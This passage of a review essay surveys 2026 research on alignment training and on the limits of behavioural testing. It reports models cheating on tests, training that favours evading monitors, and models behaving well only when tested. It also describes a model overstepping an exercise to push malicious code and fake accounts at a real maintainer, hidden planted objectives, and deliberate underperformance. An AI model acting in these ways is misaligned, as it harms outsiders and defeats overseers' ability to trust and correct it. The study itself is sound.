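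To check whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases that neither model had refused. The average gain across 20 tests was still 11 points, but it was 6 points on the 13 tests that didn't measure traits they had trained. The gain was close to zero on several of those 13, including 0.2 points on a test of scheming and −0.3 on a test of deception in the model's reasoning. So on those tests, the model seems to have improved mainly by refusing more often. Refusing can be the right response to a harmful request, but it is weak evidence of a broad change in values. The coding result is more convincing, because refusals fell by half while the score on the remaining cases rose by 22 points.

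The gains were also smaller on more realistic tests. They averaged 3.6 points on the 16 tests based on data from real use, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The realistic tests may have left less room for improvement, or the model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the training by teaching the model to give bad medical advice. Its score on general alignment questions fell by only 0.07, compared with 0.46 for another model. But the other model had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, so the usual kind of reinforcement learning might have provided the same protection.

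### Unintended lessons

Training for one value can change others, and not always for the better. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* reports an experiment with 15 values and eight open-weight models. For each value, the researchers collected pairs of responses in which only one expressed it, and trained the models to prefer that response. They also told the models in a system prompt to express the value.

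Unsurprisingly, models trained for justice also expressed fairness, and those trained for honesty also expressed transparency and respect. But training for each value, even legality or privacy, made the models more empathetic and more inclined to validate what users said. Training for honesty, empathy or legality made them refuse harmful requests more often, while training for creativity made them comply more often, even more than training for deception or violence did.

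These side effects may arise because preferred and rejected responses differ in more than the intended value. If responses that respect privacy also tend to be warmer, the comparisons reward warmth too. But the system prompt may have caused part of the change. The instruction-tuned Mistral model expressed the target value in 4.5 percent of its answers after training alone, 42.9 percent with the prompt alone, and 48.8 percent with both.

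An interpretability team at Google DeepMind found a simpler unintended lesson when it trained Gemini 3 Flash on a list of desirable traits. To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, the team gave it examples of unclear requests followed by suitable questions. The model then asked for clarification about everything, even "What is 1+1?" Each example was sensible, but the examples fit "always ask" as well as they fit "ask when the request is unclear." Gold's bold learner makes the same mistake. Examples of clear requests with direct answers would correct the model's behavior.

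The team used an AI model to find patterns that were too common in the training conversations. One was opening with emotional validation, which the team suspected led Gemini to accept users' delusions. Removing conversations with such openings reduced the share of responses that opened this way from 26 to 20 percent, but did not make the model better at resisting delusions. A model can therefore learn a habit from its training data that isn't reflected in its test scores.

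Training on conversations that demonstrated the traits generally worked well, improving Gemini's behavior on four tests that differed from the training in important ways. In one, Gemini played a therapist whose client had delusions. In another, an AI auditor spent five turns trying to provoke it into violating a trait. In the other two, Gemini was an agent under pressure to break rules or protect itself.

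Documents describing Gemini as having these traits also helped on most of the tests, and often added to the effect of the conversations. But they worked only after weeks of failed attempts. Early versions taught the model to list the traits when asked, but not to show them reliably in conversation. Because the new conversations contained no tool use, some versions of the model also became worse at using tools, which on a test could look like refusing to do something harmful.

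### When later training rewards cheating

Better alignment data may not help if other training rewards the wrong behavior. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that encourage it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports an experiment on this with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Some copies first went through character training based on rules, and others through training based on values. All of them then went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating, and neither kind of character training prevented them from learning to cheat.

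Commercial models also cheat. Britain's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that every model it analyzed sometimes tried to cheat on tests of cybersecurity skills. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 did so most often, in 14.1 percent of attempts, compared with 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the blackmail test or similar tests. Those methods evidently did not eliminate cheating.

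More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI attributes much of the variation in cheating to how developers train their models, including alignment training. If that is right, better training could reduce cheating. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

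Penalizing cheating during training works only if the model is caught often enough. Suppose cheating earns 10 extra points, the penalty for getting caught is 50, and a monitor catches one attempt in ten. The expected penalty is 5 points, so cheating still gains the model 5 points on average. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that under such conditions, training favors a model that treats safety rules as obstacles to get around. More training can then make it better at avoiding detection. If the model can also tell alignment training from other tasks, it can learn to follow the rules only during alignment training. More alignment examples of the same kind would all be consistent with that behavior.

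In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) propose a way to avoid teaching a model to hide its cheating. When a monitor detects cheating, they confine the resulting update to a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. In small models with simple monitors, deleting these weights could remove even kinds of cheating that the monitors couldn't detect, while the models still learned the intended task. The method changes how the network learns from its data, without requiring changes to the data itself.

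## Can tests of behavior show which values a model has learned?

A developer who changes a model's training data still has to find out what the model learned, usually by testing it. One clear failure can show that something went wrong, but it is harder to know what to conclude when the model passes.

### What a clean record establishes

Suppose a model gets through 3,000 test conversations without a failure. If the conversations are independent and the model fails in a share $p$ of such conversations, the chance of a clean record is

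$$(1-p)^{3000}.$$

A model that fails 0.1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Higher failure rates make a clean record even less likely, so a developer who sees one can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 percent. More generally, $n$ clean trials rule out failure rates above roughly $3/n$ at the same confidence level. A rate just under 0.1 percent would still mean almost a thousand failures in a million conversations, and lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

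The limit applies only to conversations that come from the same source as the tests. A situation that arises once in a million conversations has a 0.3 percent chance of appearing among 3,000 random ones, so the clean record provides almost no evidence of how the model would behave in it. The trials also have to be independent. If a tester wrote 30 scenarios and reworded each one 100 times, and the model's response depends only on the scenario, the 3,000 trials count as only 30 and the limit rises to about 10 percent. A clean record is even weaker evidence if the model was trained on scenarios that resemble the test.

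In April 2026, Souly, Kirk and colleagues reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that they had tested four frontier models as coding assistants in an AI lab and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. This is good evidence about those models in that kind of work. Three months later, during a test of hacking skills, a different model attacked a software project unrelated to its task.

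### The verifiability theorem

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes the worry about untested situations as a theorem. An evaluation regime is a finite test procedure and the finite set of conversations it can produce. A hypothesis specifies how the model would behave in every possible conversation, including those the tests leave out. A model is evaluation-aware if its behavior depends on a signal that carries some information about whether it is being tested. The signal could be an explicit notice or a formatting habit, and the model doesn't have to recognize it as a sign of a test. Two hypotheses are indistinguishable under a regime if, for every possible set of test results, both assign it the same probability.

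The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The tester sees the model's behavior only in the finite set of test conversations.
2. The possible hypotheses include some under which behavior depends on the signal.
3. Two different hypotheses agree on all the test conversations and disagree on some others.

To prove the result, write $r_i$ for the model's $i$-th reply, $c_i$ for the conversation up to that reply, and $s$ for the signal. Let $T$ be the probability that the tester sends the messages in a given test conversation, each in response to the conversation so far. Under hypothesis $\theta$, a test conversation with $n$ replies has the probability

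$$T\,\sum_s P(s)\,P_\theta(r_1\mid c_1,s)\cdots P_\theta(r_n\mid c_n,s).$$

Neither $T$ nor $P(s)$ depends on the hypothesis. The other factors are the model's probabilities of giving each reply, which by the third assumption are the same under both hypotheses in every test conversation. Every test conversation, and so every set of results, therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, and no method of scoring the results can tell them apart. Passing the tests narrows the possibilities to the hypotheses under which a model would have passed, but it doesn't show which of them is true.

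Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with agents that have to cross a bridge over lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, the bridge has blue guardrails. One agent avoids lava everywhere, another needs the guardrails to find its way, and a third takes a dangerous shortcut whenever there are few guardrails. All three can pass every test, but only the first is safe when half the bridges have no guardrails.

Much of this argument restates the ordinary problem of induction. The third assumption contains most of the conclusion, and the second is not necessary for the proof. The same argument applies to Goodman's green and grue emeralds, and Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that philosophers of science noticed this kind of underdetermination long ago.

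Evaluation awareness adds a difficulty that emeralds don't present, because a language model can learn to respond to any differences between the text it receives in tests and in real use. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, for example, GPT-4o misbehaved mainly when a prompt resembled its insecure-code training. A network could therefore learn the rule "behave well when it looks like a test", and more tests with the same signs of being tests can't provide evidence against that rule.

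One might reply that training favors simpler rules, which would make such conditional behavior unlikely. Santos-Grueiro answers that standard fine-tuning on a small dataset can produce it. But this only shows that a network can learn to behave conditionally if someone trains it to. The theorem doesn't address how often this happens by accident.

A second result in the same paper is more useful to a tester. Let $R$ be the setting, either test or real use, with equal probability, and let $Z$ be everything the model can observe. Write $I(Z;R)$ for the amount of information that $Z$ carries about $R$. If $V$ is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any kind of response, then

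$$V\le\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}.$$

Suppose the model's only clue to whether it is being tested or in real use is a signal that is right 60 percent of the time. This signal carries about 0.02 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so no kind of response can be more than about 20 percentage points more common in one setting than in the other. If the model has no clue, its behavior has to be the same in both. Realistic tests therefore limit how misleading a good test record can be, even if nobody knows the model's values. But the limit applies to averages over all conversations. Even if it were as low as 0.1 percentage points, a model could misbehave every time in a situation that makes up one in a thousand real conversations.

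### Does the best explanation identify the source?

Researchers can fail to identify the source of a behavior even when nothing like evaluation awareness is involved. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) measured how often this happens in vision research, using 4.5 million human judgments from a task in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. Each of the 20 vision models tested represents a picture as a list of numbers, and Avitan and Golan fitted a transformation of each model's numbers to best predict people's choices. Several fitted models predicted those choices almost as well as is possible given how inconsistent people's answers are, and none was significantly better than all the others.

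Avitan and Golan then used one of the fitted models to generate artificial choices, with as much randomness as people show, so that they knew which model had produced the data. They fitted all 20 models to these choices from scratch, including the one that had generated them, and checked which best predicted further choices about new pictures. If predictive accuracy identifies the source of the choices, the model that generated them should predict best.

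| Artificial choices used for fitting | How often the true source won |
|---|---|
| A few thousand | under 20% |
| 100,000 | under 50% |
| 4.2 million | under 80% |

Random guessing would be right 5 percent of the time, so the method works to some extent. But its accuracy leveled off, and its errors were systematic. It repeatedly picked a version of OpenAI's CLIP model when another model had generated the choices. Adding ten more candidates lowered the accuracy at 4.2 million choices to about 70 percent. When Avitan and Golan allowed less adjustment in the fitting, the true source became easier to identify, but the models predicted human choices less well.

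Explanations that cite a model's values are often just as adjustable. "It values honesty, but less than helpfulness, and less still in role-play" has weights and exceptions that can be changed to fit many results. Among other remedies, Avitan and Golan recommend choosing pictures on which the candidates disagree, and they think smarter selection matters at least as much as the amount of data. Their simulations were easier than real research in one respect, because the true source was always among the candidates. Someone who lists four possible values for a model can't be sure that the list includes the right one.

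### Stated judgment and conduct

Testers can also ask a model what it thinks is right, but an incident in July 2026 showed how much a model's answers can differ from its behavior. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

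In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this run in simulation. During long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then had the model, starting from the same summary, either continue the task or answer questions about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

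With about four additions on average, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still attacked in every run with all 16 additions. Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Claude models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

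In this task, Mythos 5 showed concern for the maintainer in its answers but didn't act on it. A tester who only asked questions would have concluded that the model cares about outsiders, and one who only watched it work would have concluded that it doesn't. If a value is a disposition that governs choices, the model's actions are stronger evidence of its values than its answers.

That doesn't mean the model weighed the harm and dismissed it. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs with an attack contained any written reasoning about harm to real people, so in many runs the question may never have come up until a researcher asked it. When it did come up, Mythos 5 often reasoned badly. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent planted for the exercise because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A human programmer who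 uses such assistants would have the same file, so it is weak evidence that the maintainer is an AI. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, all of which favored the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

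An explicit prohibition prevented attacks much better than facts about the maintainer did. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. This would fit a model that takes more notice of orders than of who might get hurt, although such a blunt section could also have made Mythos 5 suspect it was being tested.

In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 percent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did, but their written reasoning suggests they had different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, so it might attack if that were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

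Even the record of Opus 5.5 is ambiguous, because the newer Claude models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. They also warn that there is no clear way to verify a model's written reasoning, because the model under investigation produces it.

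### Looking inside, and audits with a known answer

Two models that pass the same tests may still differ internally, and those differences could help researchers decide between hypotheses about the models' values that no transcript can distinguish. In GPT-4o, for example, the features for toxic characters became more active before any misaligned answers appeared in tests. But researchers have to know how an internal difference affects behavior. A feature that responds to deception could help a model deceive people or detect when someone else is being deceptive.

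Researchers test such methods by planting an objective in a model and seeing whether auditors can discover it. In 2025, a group led by Samuel Marks trained a model to exploit its reward and conceal that objective, and three of four auditing teams discovered the objective. In another exercise that year, by Jordan Taylor and others, auditors who had access only to the models' behavior could not identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

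*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes these exercises and replaces the human auditors with an AI agent, so that the audit can be repeated many times. The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviors. The agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its planted behavior. The table shows how often at least one guess was right.

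| Tools available to the auditing agent | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a vector that pushes the model toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue, with prompts from another AI model | 58.0% |

The best tool worked from outside the network. Tools that looked inside it raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent with some models that had learned their behavior from documents, but lowered success when the models had stronger training against confessing. Auditors did worst with models that had learned from example conversations and then had this stronger training, succeeding only 22.2 percent of the time on average. With those models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

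One planted behavior was to give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and behave normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it. Auditors found it more often with a tool that made the model write users' messages instead of answering them, because the invented users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic. This suggested a hypothesis, which an auditor could then confirm with an ordinary behavioral test of how the model treated people from different companies.

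Internal evidence can also mislead. Models pushed toward honesty often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, which led the auditor to follow false leads. In a model that cheated on coding tests, a sparse autoencoder found relevant features for the format of programming problems, but the auditor didn't work out what they implied.

Planted objectives may be easier to find than ones that arise during normal training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a network, while a value that a model picks up gradually may be more spread out. Auditors of a real model also can't check their findings against a known objective, so if they find nothing, they can't tell whether there was nothing to find or they missed it.

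### A test that a claim about values could fail

The linguists' method of testing rival rules on cases where they give different answers also works for values, if testers allow for models that say one thing and do another or that notice when they are being tested. Suppose a developer claims that 200 conversations like the one about betting will teach the assistant to put the user's good ahead of the user's request. At least four rules fit those conversations. The table shows what the assistant would do under each rule when it gets the betting request, and when a woman who has given up alcohol asks for help ordering wine.

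| Rule | Betting, in chat | Wine, in chat | Wine, with a tool for placing orders | The same, without signs of a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do what is good for the user | declines | declines | declines | declines |
| Do what the user asks, except about gambling | declines | complies | complies | complies |
| Do what is good for the user, but only in chat | declines | declines | complies | complies |
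| Do what is good for the user if this may be a test | declines | declines | declines | complies |

More conversations about betting would never distinguish these rules. Asking about wine in chat would show whether the assistant makes an exception for gambling, and giving it a tool would show whether its rule applies only in chat. The conditions in the last column are the hardest to create, because testers can't be sure they have removed every sign of a test. They can check how well a classifier distinguishes their transcripts from real ones, but the model may notice signs that the classifier misses.

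Before training, the developer should record the predictions and the numbers that would count as failure. For example, the developer could predict that models trained with the 200 conversations will decline in at least 90 percent of the cases about wine and other unfamiliar subjects, and that models trained without them will decline in fewer than 20 percent. If the developer adds an exception to the rule after seeing the results, the new rule needs new test cases.

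The final step is to find out what produced the result. Two base models are each trained with and without the added conversations, using ten random seeds for each combination, for a total of 40 runs. The base model, the added conversations or the random seed could have produced the result, and comparing groups of runs that differ in only one of these separates their effects.

- If the runs differ only in their seeds, any variation comes from chance, as it did among McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies.
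- If the base model stays the same and the training set changes, the average difference measures the effect of the 200 conversations.
- If the training set stays the same and the base model changes, the average difference measures the effect of everything the base model brings with it, including its pretraining and design.

Suppose that after the added training, one base model declines in 95 percent of the unfamiliar cases and the other in 30 percent. The developer's claim then doesn't hold as a general claim about the data, because the conversations teach the intended rule only to a model with a suitable bias. Testing every combination matters because a developer who tried the new conversations on only the first base model would have missed this.

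Forty runs are practical only for fairly small models, and the results may not hold for models of other sizes, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their midtraining method.

### Predictions made before training

Several studies in 2026 tested how well training's effects on a model's values can be predicted. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a particular kind of misbehavior, such as flattery or deception. An AI model reads the data and rates how strongly and how broadly it pushes toward misbehavior. A simple formula then combines these ratings with how common that misbehavior was in the model before training and after other training runs.

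Chen and colleagues tested the method on datasets and models that they had not used to develop it, including five models more capable than the rest. When they compared a case where the misbehavior increased with one where it didn't, the method gave the first a higher probability about 80 percent of the time. Guessing would do so 50 percent of the time, and leading AI models that read examples and gave a forecast did so 48 to 65 percent of the time. But the researchers measured misbehavior with multiple-choice questions, and when they used the method to remove harmful training examples, the benefit in open conversations was unclear.

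*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* compares ways of predicting how training on one value will affect others. Its tests put models in situations where two values lead to different actions. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted these effects, with a rank correlation of 0.05 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). The best methods compared a model's internal activity when it acted on each value and reached 0.45, which still leaves most of the pattern unexplained.

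The method in *From Data to Behavior* (2026) also uses information available before training. In one test on a model with 32 billion parameters, it correctly predicted that a hidden behavior would increase, but it predicted a rate of 23.2 percent and the actual rate was 63.4 percent. Two simpler methods, based on keywords and meaning, predicted no change.

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 50 demonstrations of one trait at a time and measured the effect on 23 other traits. They then compared these effects with several kinds of prediction.

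| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation with the actual effects |
|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
| Asking the same model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, without access to the results | about 0.35 at best |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The trained model's own forecasts | 0.24 |

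The best prediction came from running the experiment on another model, which requires no theory of why values generalize as they do. The average effect of training on other traits was also a surprisingly good predictor, which means much of the change had little to do with the trait in the demonstrations. Almost any fine-tuning moved one of the models back toward its pretrained-only version. Each combination of trait, method and model had only one run, so chance may account for some of the prediction errors.

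Some of the changes were hard to guess from the traits' names. Training on cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests and less caring toward users, the opposite of what one would expect from human psychology. Training a model to claim that it is sentient made it more concerned with preserving itself. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning, even if the trait being trained seems harmless.
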